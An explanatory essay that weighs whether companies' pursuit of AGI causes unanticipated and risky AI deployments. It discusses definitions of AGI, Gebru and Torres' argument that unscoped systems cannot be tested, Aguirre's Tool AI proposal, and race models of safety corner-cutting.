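# Does aiming at artificial general intelligence cause unanticipated and risky AI deployments?

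## What the dispute is about

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a contested term for AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do. Several leading AI companies say they are trying to build it. Their critics argue that this goal is itself dangerous because it leads the companies to make systems whose uses nobody can foresee and to release them too early. Others attribute the unforeseen uses to the number and variety of people who take up any popular tool, or argue that companies would have built the same systems for commercial reasons, whatever their stated goals.

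Before a company can sell an insulin pump, a regulator asks what the pump is for, which patients will wear it and what happens when the tubing blocks. The answers determine which tests the pump needs. The use for which a maker offers a product is called its intended purpose, and safety tests and product law usually depend on a statement of it. A doctor who uses the pump for something else knows that nobody has checked it for that use.

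When Meta released its chatbot model Muse Spark in April 2026, it published sample requests in *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026). They included requests for a sudoku game to play in a web browser, a tutorial on a particular coffee machine, advice for a pescatarian with high cholesterol on which foods to avoid, and scores for two people's yoga poses. These examples are far from a complete list of the model's uses. Meta can forbid some uses, but it cannot list all the others.

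### One model, many tasks

Muse Spark is a general-purpose AI system, meaning that it performs many different tasks and is not sold for one defined job. A general-purpose system does not have to be AGI.

Engineers have often built AI by choosing the task first. AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind launched in 2020, predicts the three-dimensional structures of proteins and can't do unrelated tasks such as drafting a cover letter. Engineers build a large language model, the kind of system behind most chatbots, without first choosing a specific task for it. In the first phase, called pretraining, they train it to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing. To predict the text of French letters and computer programs, the model has to learn some French and some programming, and it gains many other abilities in the same way without anyone programming them individually.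 Developers then train the model further, partly by rewarding good answers (reinforcement learning), until it follows instructions and works through problems.

The user specifies the task last, in their own words. The model gives medical advice to someone who asks about a rash, then legal advice to the next person, who asks about a lease.

Meta reports that the gains from reinforcement learning carried over to tasks that were not in Muse Spark's training. This is good for the company, but it makes it hard to list the uses that need testing, because the training aims at competence on tasks that nobody has named yet. Meta did anticipate some uses, such as health questions, and worked with more than 1,000 physicians on the training data for them.

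Deployment means making a system available to the public, to chosen customers or inside an organisation. Meta released Muse Spark to the public through its app and website, and gave a few selected outsiders a private preview of the programming interface. It later began adding Muse Spark to search bars and group chats in WhatsApp, Instagram and its other apps, where it could reach people who had not sought out a chatbot. Deployment inside a company is much harder for outsiders to see. For example, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, mentions in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI now writes much of Anthropic's own code.

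### What AGI means, and to whom

The best-known definition comes from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, whose charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company's web page *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses the term more loosely, for AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans".

For several years, the definition of AGI had large financial consequences for Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were to lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI, so the companies needed a way to tell when that had happened. In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that under an undisclosed 2023 agreement, AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. In October 2025, as Willison (2026) recounts in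 *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the companies gave an independent panel of experts the job of verifying any declaration of AGI. In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this to mean that the clause no longer applied, and the news site The Decoder also reported that it was gone.

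The profit test matters because if AGI is defined as $100 billion of profit, a company pursuing AGI is doing the same thing as a company pursuing money, and nobody could tell which motive led to a release. But the test may have been added to the older requirement that AGI outperform humans at valuable work, according to The Decoder's summary of the report. Also, a contract clause that settles who owns what is weak evidence of what OpenAI's researchers thought they were building.

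Researchers have their own definitions of AGI. In 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test", which measures progress toward human-level AI by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) compares this test with rival proposals and finds that they differ on what is worth measuring. In their "Levels of AGI" framework, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind reject economic value as the only measure and leave out physical tasks. By contrast, the coffee test suggested by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak requires a machine to walk into an average American home and make coffee.

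Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that the shared term "AGI" creates an "illusion of consensus" about where the field is going. They count eight notions of generality in machine learning alone, including the variety of tasks a system performs, the variety of data it takes in, and its ability to handle new tasks.

### Which companies state the goal

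OpenAI states the aim of building AGI most plainly. Its charter commits it to "attempt to directly build safe and beneficial AGI", though it would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others do so. In April 2026, its chief executive restated the mission in *Our principles* as getting "truly general AI" to as many people as possible (Altman, 2026).

Google DeepMind is a little more guarded. On its website, it describes AI "and ultimately" AGI as a force that could transform the world and says it was founded in 2010 to try to build general AI systems, but it does not quite call AGI its goal. In 2022, however, DeepMind described AGI as its long-term aim. In an article, Google Cloud, Google's computing-services arm, also calls AGI a goal, though one that "remains conceptual".

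Anthropic avoids the term "AGI". Its *Making AI systems you can rely on* describes the company's purpose as the responsible development of "advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. In the October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei, its chief executive, called AGI an imprecise term that had gathered hype and said he preferred "powerful AI". By this he means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to work alone on a task for days or weeks, and running in millions of copies. For intellectual work, that standard is, if anything, higher than the one in OpenAI's charter. Amodei also dislikes hearing company leaders talk as though creating such a system were their personal mission. Still, Anthropic says it aims to build systems at the frontier, and Amodei expects frontier systems to meet his definition soon, so the company seems to have much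 the same ambition as those that say they are aiming at AGI.

Meta describes "personal superintelligence" as an assistant that can help anyone, anywhere, with what matters most to them. Superintelligence usually means AI far beyond human ability, but Meta's description sounds more like a product. Fortune (2025) argued in August that Meta's real mission was still to improve the products that keep people engaged on its platforms, where advertising brings in nearly all its revenue. The magazine contrasted Meta with two start-ups, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, whose central mission it said was AGI and superintelligence.

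Microsoft comes closest to disclaiming the pursuit of AGI. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its AI division, rejects "narratives about a race to AGI" and proposes "humanist superintelligence" instead. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) describes this as a set of systems that address particular problems and tend to keep to one domain, such as medical diagnosis. Two facts weaken the disclaimer. One of his three leading applications is a companion for everyone who wants one, to help them learn, get things done and feel supported, which covers more than one domain. And Microsoft had not been free to pursue AGI research of its own, because its deal with OpenAI barred it from doing so and capped the size of the models it could train, as Fortune (2025) reported when Suleyman announced his new team.

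### Three explanations

The view that pursuing AGI causes unanticipated and risky deployments, the goal explanation for short, contains two claims that people often treat as one. The first is that a company that wants AGI will choose to build a system that does everything over a product for a specific task, and will end up with what the researchers Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres call an unscoped system, one with no defined task or operating conditions to test it against. In a 2025 paper, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe a related habit called "generality debt", in which developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it should do and for whom.

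The other claim is that the goal makes companies release systems sooner, or to more people, than they otherwise would. Either claim could be true without the other. A company might build the most general model it can and keep it in the laboratory for years, and a company with no interest in AGI might rush out a badly tested diet app.

The uptake explanation holds that unanticipated deployments come mainly from the number and variety of users, because enough different people with a flexible tool will always find uses its makers never imagined. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain calls a technology's capacity for this kind of change "generativity". Personal computers had it even though their makers weren't aiming at AGI.

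According to the commercial explanation, profit, competition and training methods lead companies to build general-purpose systems and release them hastily, whether or not they are aiming at AGI. A single model that serves every customer is attractive to sell, and companies feel pressure from a rival's launch date whatever their stated mission.

### Three kinds of surprise

"Unanticipated" can mean several things, and the explanations do better or worse depending on which one is at issue.

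Some uses of an AI system are impossible to predict before its release. Suppose a chatbot comes out in March, a new card game becomes popular in schools in June, and children discover that the chatbot can work out an opponent's hand from the order of the discards. A review in February could not have caught this use because the game did not exist yet.

Other uses are merely unforeseen, meaning that someone could have predicted them but the company did not. Suppose a firm launches a homework tutor for teenagers without asking whether they will confide in it about trouble at home, a possibility that a school counsellor would have raised.

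Other uses surprise the public even though the company foresaw and accepted them. For example, a company might release a new voice feature on schedule after an employee warns in a memo that fraudsters will use it to impersonate people's grandchildren on the phone.

The remedies also differ. Better forecasting would help the tutoring firm but not with the voice feature, where the forecast was fine. OpenAI's stated position doesn't fit neatly into any one of these categories. Altman writes that AI development has brought many surprises and "more are still to come", and that the company handles the uncertainty by deploying systems in stages and learning from what happens, a policy known as iterative deployment. OpenAI has therefore foreseen and accepted that there will be surprises, even if it could not have predicted any particular one.

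### What it means to say the goal "drives" deployments

The claim that aiming at AGI causes risky deployments compares a real company with one nobody has observed, which has the same engineers, investors and rivals but no ambition to build AGI. If that company would have made the same deployment, and it would have been as risky, then the ambition caused neither the deployment nor its risk.

Usually the answer will be a matter of degree. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a company aiming at AGI has a 60% chance of releasing a poorly tested chatbot in a given year, and that an otherwise identical company without that goal has a 50% chance. The goal then adds ten percentage points, but five-sixths of the risk would exist without it. Borhane Blili-Hamelin, a critic of AGI, made a roughly similar concession in an interview with Hendrix (2025), in *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial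 Intelligence Research?* He said that every problem of bad science his group had identified exists independently of AGI, and that the vagueness of the term makes such problems worse. He was talking about research standards, not product releases, but a careful proponent of the goal explanation would say much the same about both.

The answer also depends on whether one imagines removing the term "AGI" or the ambition behind it. Anthropic's case suggests that removing the term alone changes little. Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of the 2025 paper, said in the same interview that AGI works as a narrative for advancing whatever technology people in power already want to advance. If she is right, they would find another narrative, so the relevant comparison is with a world without the ambition.

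It is hard to isolate the effect of pursuing AGI by imagining a company without that goal but with the same commercial motives, because the goal can itself give a company reason to seek revenue. In 2019 OpenAI explained that its research needed a great deal of capital for computing power. It said that building a product was the obvious way to pay for this but would change its focus, so it would license some of its "pre-AGI" technology instead. In a case like that, the immediate cause of a deal is commercial, but the company needs the money because it is pursuing AGI.

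The answer may also depend on whether one imagines a single company or the whole industry without the goal of AGI. Amodei thinks the basic development of AI is "fundamentally driven by powerful market forces", and if so, a single company that gave up on AGI might only have left room for a competitor. An entire industry without the goal could have developed differently. Neither case can be tested directly, so the evidence has to come from comparing companies with different aims, including firms such as Character.AI, which offers conversation with invented characters. These comparisons depend on classifying the companies correctly, which is hard with Meta because it talks as if it has the goal but, by Fortune's account, doesn't run its business that way.

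## The case that a system meant to do everything cannot be tested for safety

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who once co-led Google's team on AI ethics, and the philosopher Émile Torres made the best-known version of this case in "The TESCREAL Bundle", a paper that the journal First Monday published in 2024. In the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprints, they contrast products that have specific applications, which engineers know how to evaluate, with "undefined systems like 'AGI'", which "cannot be appropriately tested for safety". Their reasoning has four steps:

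1. Engineers test a product against a defined task and defined operating conditions.
2. A system that its maker advertises for any task in any environment has neither.
3. No test can therefore show what people should and should not use such a system for.
4. The pursuit of AGI produces systems of this kind.

If all four hold, companies that pursue AGI will keep producing systems that nobody can show to be safe. Gebru and Torres think this is already happening. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of their paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Jaiswal (2025) quotes them as saying that the quest for AGI has resulted in "current (real, non-AGI) systems that are unscoped and thus unsafe".

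In much of the paper, Gebru and Torres trace the ambition to build AGI back through transhumanism, the movement to enhance human beings with technology, to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They use the acronym "TESCREAL" for seven overlapping ideologies that they believe drive the race to build AGI. The engineering argument does not depend on any of this, because an inventor's beliefs do not affect how hard a machine is to test.

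The argument's first step comes from Gebru's experience as a circuit designer. In an interview for The Markup's *Building Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2022), she explained that electronic components come with a datasheet, which engineers read before using a part in a design. Based on tests, the datasheet may list the part as suitable for railways but not for life-support machines. Gebru and her colleagues proposed similar sheets for the datasets that developers use to train AI. With Margaret Mitchell, she also proposed "model cards", which list a model's characteristics and the tests its developer has run on it. Large AI companies now publish such documents with most of their major models. But a developer can rule out a use such as life support only if someone has thought of that use.

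In *Frugal AI*, Gebru (2026) illustrates the second step by comparing speech recognition with ChatGPT. A speech recogniser turns speech into text, and everyone knows how the two should correspond. ChatGPT can take any kind of input and produce any kind of output. She adds that nobody designs a single vehicle to carry one person, a hundred people or helicopters, by land, sea or any other way a customer might imagine.

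Her example of the damage is Whisper, an OpenAI model that transcribes speech and translates between languages. She says older speech recognisers made mistakes but did not make up whole passages. She has heard that doctors now use Whisper for notes on patients, and that it invents text. In one case she recounts, Whisper transcribed a remark about a man's necklace as a claim that he had a "terror knife" and had killed people. Without the recording, nobody can check what the speaker said.

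Whisper is a poor example for her argument, though. Transcribing and translating speech is a fairly narrow job, and testers can compare the output with what the speaker said, which is how people know that it can include things nobody said. This fault probably comes more from how the model generates text than from any ambition to build a system that does everything. A company that used the same method to build a transcriber only for doctors could well get the same fault.

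Galactica, a language model that Meta put online in 2022, fits the argument better. Meta advertised it as able to summarise academic papers, solve maths problems "and more", a phrase that gives testers very little to work with. According to Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, the public demonstration lasted three days, and users got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense on subjects from crushed glass to antisemitism. Still, ordinary users found the problem in that time with no special equipment, so a few dozen people typing awkward questions for a week before the launch would probably have found it too. The case therefore supports the weaker claim that the failure was unforeseen, rather than that it was unforeseeable.

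### Two lists of tests

Gebru also says that someone who wants to help radiologists should gather data and define the model's specific purpose, and should not claim to be building a superhuman doctor. A hypothetical product with such a purpose would type what a radiologist dictates as she looks at a scan.

The maker first writes down the operating conditions: adult radiologists dictate in English about X-rays, CT and MRI scans, using a desk microphone in a quiet room, and read the text before they sign it. These conditions more or less determine the tests.

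- Play recorded dictations for which two typists have agreed on the correct text, and count the wrong, missing and added words.
- Count separately the errors that could change a patient's treatment, such as dropping the "no" from "no fracture", swapping left and right, or turning 4 mm into 4 cm.
- Play silence, coughing and a ringing telephone. The tool should type nothing.
- Repeat all this with the accents and speaking speeds of the people who work in the hospital, and set a minimum score for every group.
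- Plant mistakes in finished reports and see how many of them the radiologists catch before signing.
- Cut the network connection in the middle of a sentence and check that the tool warns the speaker.

Each of these has a right answer, or at least a score that a radiologist could call good enough. The results also help predict how often the tool will fail. Suppose it types 3,000 reports without once dropping a "no". If its true failure rate were one report in 1,000, this would happen only about 5% of the time (0.999 to the power of 3,000 is roughly 0.05), so the maker can be fairly confident that the true rate is lower. This holds only for reports like those in the sample. The maker can say so on the label and add that nobody has tried the tool in a noisy emergency department.

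Suppose the same tester has to write the list for a general assistant. Somebody may use it for dictation, so she starts by copying out everything above. Then she adds health questions, tenancy disputes, homework, computer code and wedding speeches, and the list is still far from complete. She has no correct text to compare a wedding speech with. A good answer to "should I worry about this lump?" is different for a doctor than for a frightened fifteen-year-old, and the assistant may not know which of them is asking. The tester can't write down the operating conditions either, because the user might type one line or talk for six hours, might be drunk, or might have connected the assistant to a bank account. On the part of the label that lists what the assistant is not for, she can write down whatever the company forbids, but she has to guess at the rest.

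Some users can avoid this problem. If the radiology department replaces its dictation tool with the general assistant, it can run the whole radiology list on the assistant, because it has chosen a task and knows the conditions. A general model becomes testable once somebody, not necessarily its maker, decides what to use it for. Gebru and Torres's argument is therefore weaker against a model that a hospital buys, adapts and checks than against a chatbot released directly to the public, where the person with the lump has no department to check it.

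### Putting off the decision

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would say that the maker of the general assistant has run up a "generality debt". They modelled the phrase on "technical debt", the programmers' term for shortcuts that save work now but usually create more of it later. The hospital's testers do some of the work the maker postponed. A parent who discovers what a child has been asking a chatbot does some more, without the training or the access to the model that the maker's engineers had.

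The same paper objects that most papers leave "generality" undefined even when their whole argument depends on it, and that this hides a choice about which kinds of generality are worth having. A model that works in forty more languages is more general than its predecessor, and so is a model that can handle video. A laboratory with money for only one of these has to choose which users matter more to it, and it can avoid stating that choice by calling the result progress towards AGI.

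They first want researchers to state their goals in highly specific terms. Otherwise, they argue, the people who build a system settle its details as they like, and outsiders may believe that it achieves something it does not. They also want the field to pursue many goals at once and to divide computing power among them, whereas AGI now takes a great deal of it. Finally, they want users, experts in other subjects and the people whom a technology affects to help choose the goals, partly because such people can raise problems that the engineers had not anticipated. This last proposal bears directly on unforeseen uses, since it would mean, for example, that the developers of a homework tutor consult a school counsellor before launching it.

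They also consider the opposing view that AGI is a good goal and only needs a better definition. Their main example of an attempt to define it better is Morris and colleagues' "Levels of AGI" framework. They grant that the framework addresses some of their complaints, and that they cannot rule out a version of the AGI goal that avoids the rest. They answer that people like AGI as a goal because it offers the whole field a single vision, which conflicts with having many specific goals, and that the word has picked up so much hype that careful definitions won't fix the problem.

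A better definition of AGI would not help much with testing. Morris and colleagues took their idea of levels from the standard that grades self-driving features in cars. That standard pairs each grade with the conditions in which the feature works, such as motorways in daylight below a certain speed, which gives a tester somewhere to start. Even an exact definition of AGI would only let a company determine when it has reached AGI, not whether the system is safe for reading a scan.

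Many researchers seem to share the preference for specific benefits over a grand goal. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a leading scientific society in the field, surveyed researchers for a report it published in 2025, and 77% of respondents prioritized AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over the direct pursuit of AGI. This is some evidence that AI research can do without AGI as its goal, but hardly evidence that general systems are untestable. People who want an acceptable balance of risk and benefit presumably think it can be measured.

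### Tools instead of AGI

People who worry that humans will lose control of AI make a similar recommendation for different reasons. One of them is the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. In Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, he describes AGI as a combination of three properties: autonomy (acting without supervision), generality (breadth) and intelligence (skill at mental tasks). He worries least about systems with only one of these. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous, a small language model is general, and AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, is highly capable at one task. Two properties together make a system more useful and more dangerous. Aguirre wants developers to stop before they combine all three at a high level, and to build what he calls "Tool AI"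 instead. He does not claim that tools are inherently safe, and compares them to a chainsaw and AGI to a pet tiger.

Aguirre is more exact than Gebru about what would count as safe enough. He thinks people should make the important decisions themselves, and that where a system acts on its own, its maker should guarantee limits on what it can do. Such a guarantee would include a numerical probability for some event and a reason to believe the number. Engineers in other dangerous fields already publish figures like the average time between failures. For AI, he hopes to get such guarantees partly from formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property, for example that a person can always shut it down.

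Part of Gebru and Torres's argument wouldn't apply to a proof like that, because the proof doesn't need a list of uses. The off switch would work whether the system was writing a wedding speech or advising on a tenancy dispute. But the proof wouldn't protect a tenant from bad advice, since nobody has mathematically defined good advice to a tenant.

Aguirre and Gebru also disagree about which systems are the problem. Aguirre does not object to generality itself. He counts as tools both systems that passively answer questions and general systems that reach a human but not a superhuman level, and he describes most current AI as leaving people closely involved in the work. AI agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision have since become common, which brings the industry nearer to what he fears. By his standards an ordinary chatbot is a manageable product, whereas Gebru regards the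 chatbot as the mistake. Yet his answer to whether people can manage even tools is "a clear...maybe", as they could help someone make a chemical weapon, impersonate people on a large scale or manipulate their own users. He also admits that doing without AGI would delay some cures, but argues that the delay is worth accepting because almost everyone would still be alive to benefit.

Autonomy makes it even harder to predict what a system will be doing. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI*, an AI safety researcher with some knowledge of reliability engineering says that in one sense its methods obviously don't carry over to AGI. The researcher gives the example of an AGI told to make its owner $250 billion the way Jeff Bezos did with Amazon, by starting an innovative company, growing it and running it. A tester could not specify the operating conditions for this job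 beforehand, because most of the job is working out what to do.

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed a different design in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He imagined many AI services, each with a bounded task, that together could do what people want from an AGI. One might translate a contract, for instance, and another might check the translation. Aguirre similarly suggests combining AI components, none of them close to AGI, with ordinary software so that people can follow what each part is doing.

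Gebru's alternative looks much like these, though she comes to it from a concern for small organisations. She works with several that build language technology for particular communities, including Te Hiku Media for Māori, Lesan for Ethiopian languages and Ghana NLP for Ghanaian ones. She proposes that they form a federation, share data and offer customers a single interface to all of them. Each would keep building for a context it knows well.

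If a collection of services can together do almost anything, then it has no more of a defined task than a single general model does, and a tester who has passed every service has still not tested the whole. Two services that each work well could pass an error from one to the other. A translation service might render an ambiguous clause one way, and a legal service might build its advice on that reading. Circuit designers have the same problem with their components and have learned to work despite it. The collection would still be easier to deal with than a single model, because each service would have its own datasheet. An engineer investigating the bad legal advice could find out which service had gone beyond what its maker had tested.

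### How well the argument holds up

A product can have an endless range of uses and still have a clear specification. A personal computer will run almost any program, and a spreadsheet will add up a wedding budget or a hospital's stock of morphine. Their makers test the operations rather than every use, checking, for example, that a column adds up correctly and that a saved file opens again. If the wedding budget is wrong because the user left out an expense, that is her mistake, and she can find it by reading her own formulas.

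Gebru and Torres can reply that responsibility is divided differently with a chatbot. The maker of a spreadsheet answers for its operations, and the user answers for the task. But when somebody asks a chatbot how much tax relief to claim for working at home, the chatbot does the whole task. Its maker can check that the computer multiplied all the numbers in the model correctly, but that does not show whether the advice is right, so the maker cannot vouch for the operations and leave the rest to the user. This seems a good reply, but it changes the argument. Breadth is no longer enough to make a system untestable. The system must also carry out the open-ended range of tasks itself and have no specification at any level, which is true of chatbots and false of computers.

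Testers can also do a lot without a complete list of uses. They can draw thousands of requests from fields such as medicine, law and programming, and measure how often the answers are wrong. They can also test for behavior that is unacceptable in any use, such as inventing the dose of a drug or explaining how to make a nerve agent.

Critics doubt that broad tests are as broad as they look. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite work by Saxon and colleagues on "holistic" benchmarks, which are sets of questions that developers use to rate a model's overall ability. In practice, such a benchmark tends to be a bundle of unrelated narrow tasks that don't always match what users need. Testers also can't test for a harm until someone has thought of it, and random sampling misses rare uses. A use that makes up one conversation in 100,000 has only about a 3% chance of appearing in a sample of 3,000.

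But the third step in Gebru and Torres's argument is too strong. A company that has tested its assistant thoroughly on drug interactions knows something about that use. It could publish a datasheet that lists the uses it has tested and warns that nobody has checked the others. It can't honestly offer the assistant for everything based on those results. Much of the problem therefore lies in what the company offers the model for, which it could change without changing the model. The same model can be tested if a hospital adopts it for dictation, but not if its maker invites everyone to use it for whatever they like.

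A narrow purpose does not guarantee safety either, as one of Gebru's examples shows. She told The Markup about a Palestinian man who was arrested after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" post as "attack them". She was explaining the danger of language models that write fluently, since readers had no sign of an error in the text. But translating posts is a well-defined task, and testers could have measured how often the software turned harmless greetings into threats. The harm also depended on someone treating a machine translation as grounds for an arrest, and a narrow tool can be misused that way just as easily.

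The argument's least supported step is the claim that aiming at AGI leads to unscoped systems. Pretraining produces a general model whether or not its developers care about AGI, and general models sell. Gebru's descriptions of the industry tend to support this objection. In 2022 she said that documenting a model properly could mean hiring five people instead of the planned one and spending three years on a product the company wanted in a month, so it was not going to happen. She also said that managers discourage staff from looking for bias or misinformation because they would have to fix whatever turned up, and compared this to a drug company that avoids testing for side effects so as not to find any. These motives have little to do with AGI, and a company selling a diet app could have all of them.

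She does blame the goal itself elsewhere. In a February 2023 talk at Stanford, reported in The Stanford Daily's *‘Utopia for Whom?’* (2023), she called trying to build AGI "an inherently unsafe practice" and asked for "well-scoped, well-defined systems" instead. Most plausibly, the goal matters because it changes how developers regard a system without a defined scope. A firm that sells dictation software would see an ability to write wedding speeches as a distraction, and perhaps as a sign that something had gone wrong. A laboratory that wants AGI has reason to count the same ability as progress, and is less likely to remove or restrict it.

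Gebru also has some evidence that large general models make it harder for anyone else to build narrow ones. When OpenAI or Meta announced a big model, she says, investors told small language-technology organisations to close. For example, Meta said that its No Language Left Behind, a single model, could translate between 200 languages, 55 of them African, and investors concluded that the problem was solved. Potential customers told the small organisations to come back when they covered more languages. If this is typical, the large companies' choices affect what the whole industry builds, and comparing one company with another would not show this effect. But No Language Left Behind only translates, so its task is narrow even though it covers many languages. And the customers who asked for more languages wanted convenience, which a supplier can provide without any interest in AGI.

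## The case that aiming at AGI makes companies release sooner and more widely

The pursuit of AGI can explain risky releases, as well as why companies build general models, only if it gives companies a reason to release those models to the public early. Between them, company leaders and their critics have suggested four reasons. The first company to build AGI might gain a decisive advantage. The research is so expensive that the company has to sell products to fund it. Releasing weaker systems might be the best way to learn to handle stronger ones. Finally, the eventual benefit might seem large enough to excuse some harm along the way.

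### A prize for the first to arrive

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later sued it, testified in April 2026 that Google had all the money, computers and talent in AI around the time OpenAI was founded, and that "there was no counterbalance", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried about AGI development becoming "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", but also concluded that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because advocacy alone would not be enough.

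In April 2026 Altman wrote on his blog that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that "makes people do crazy things". His remedy, which Euronews (2026) also quoted, was to share the technology broadly so that nobody has the ring. Someone who fears a single owner of AGI has a reason to release it as widely as possible, whereas ownership would matter much less to them if they saw AI as ordinary software.

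*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of a race to build AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between zero and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winning team's safety level.

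A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e. Here e is the "enmity" between teams, which runs from 0 (a team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

In one example, two teams compete with a maximum capability of 1 and full enmity, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. Both have chosen the same safety level, so each has an even chance of winning. One team considers cutting its safety by 0.01.

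- The cut raises its chance of winning by about 0.01. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, which here is just s, so the team gains about 0.01 × s.
- The cut also makes its AI 0.01 more likely to cause a disaster. This costs the team something only if it would have won anyway, which happens half the time, so it loses about 0.005.

The cut therefore benefits the team as long as s is above 0.5. The other team reasons the same way, so both settle at 0.5, where the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams the chance is 80%, because each team would win only a fifth of the time without the cut and so has less to lose by making it.

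If there are again two teams but the enmity is halved, a team still gets half the value of a success when its rival wins. The gain from the cut in safety falls to 0.005 × s, which is never more than the loss. Both teams therefore choose total safety, and the chance of disaster is zero.

AGI affects this model only through e. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first AI will be powerful and transformative, which can make second place worth very little. In most markets second place is worth a good deal, since the second-largest phone maker still sells a lot of phones. So in this model, aiming at AGI makes a company reckless only by leading it to believe, rightly or wrongly, that the winner takes nearly everything. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) identifies as a key issue whether the winner could turn a technological lead into a decisive advantage, and argues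 that worrying about this could drive otherwise responsible actors to cut corners. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly argues that investors normally benefit from delaying a costly and irreversible decision, but gain less by waiting if they might come second.

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that the race becomes more dangerous when teams have more information. For two teams at full enmity, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67% once each team knows its own capability. AI companies publish test scores with most of their major releases, so they know a fair amount about their own position and each other's.

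*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development while racing an opponent. They responded to what the opponent had just done, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. This supports the idea that races encourage risk-taking, but it fits less well with the idea that the goal of AGI does, because competition was enough to produce the effect in a game where nobody was going to build AGI.

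In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) tried to measure how much of the industry's speed comes from competition for a prize. Gan modelled three laboratories during the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The laboratories get through this period in 18 months if they race, and in 69 months if they follow a common rule on how much computing power goes to research. If racing at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, competition for the prize accounts for about 65% of the extra risk from racing; if the chance is 25%, it accounts for about 44%. The rest comes from each laboratory's neglect of the danger it creates for the others. But Gan assumed that racing laboratories put half their computing power into research, then set the strength of the competition so that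 they would choose to, which meant that competition had to supply whatever motive the other factors could not. Also, the prize in the model is commercial leadership, which a company can want without caring about AGI.

All these models describe how fast companies develop AI, not when they release it to the public. A company that thought it was months from winning the race might well keep its best model for its own researchers and tell competitors nothing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that racing will promote secrecy. The models also assume that a disaster ruins every team, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out about Armstrong and colleagues' version. But when a chatbot gives a teenager bad advice, most of the harm falls on the teenager. Whatever a company believes about AGI, it has less reason to guard against that harm than against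 a catastrophe that would also destroy the company.

The launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 shows how hard it is to tell a race to AGI from a race to market. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* (The Atlantic, 2023) that the company's leaders rushed the chatbot out after hearing that Anthropic was developing one. Both companies wanted to build very powerful AI. But launching that chatbot first would not have given either a decisive advantage, and two companies selling ordinary consumer apps might have done the same.

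### Paying for the research

OpenAI wrote in its charter that it expected to need "substantial resources". Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports that by 2017 OpenAI's founders were considering a for-profit subsidiary to support their research, and that much of Musk's testimony concerned the search for enough funding to compete with Google. Altman testified in May 2026 that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise the money needed to develop safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). If he is right, a company aiming at AGI needs investors to pay for computing power, and those investors will eventually want revenue, for which public subscriptions are an obvious source.

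Altman has also acknowledged that it looks "weird" for OpenAI to buy huge amounts of computing power while its revenue is relatively small. He attributes the purchases to a belief in future prosperity for everyone. A company that commits to spending before it has the revenue to cover it has less freedom to hold back a product that could help pay for it.

Critics think talk of AGI is a large part of how AI companies attract investment. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues that companies sustain investment in data centres by saying that AGI is always on the horizon. Mocle (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, calls AGI "a marketing tool and investment pitch". She cites an estimate that five large technology companies put $197 billion into AI infrastructure in 2024, partly on the assumption that more infrastructure would eventually produce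 AGI.

This criticism fits the goal explanation less well than it seems to. If AGI is a sales pitch, companies talk about it because they want money, which is close to the commercial explanation. A pitch can still cause releases, because a company that has told its investors AGI is near needs something impressive to show them. But the company would face that pressure whether or not it sincerely held the goal.

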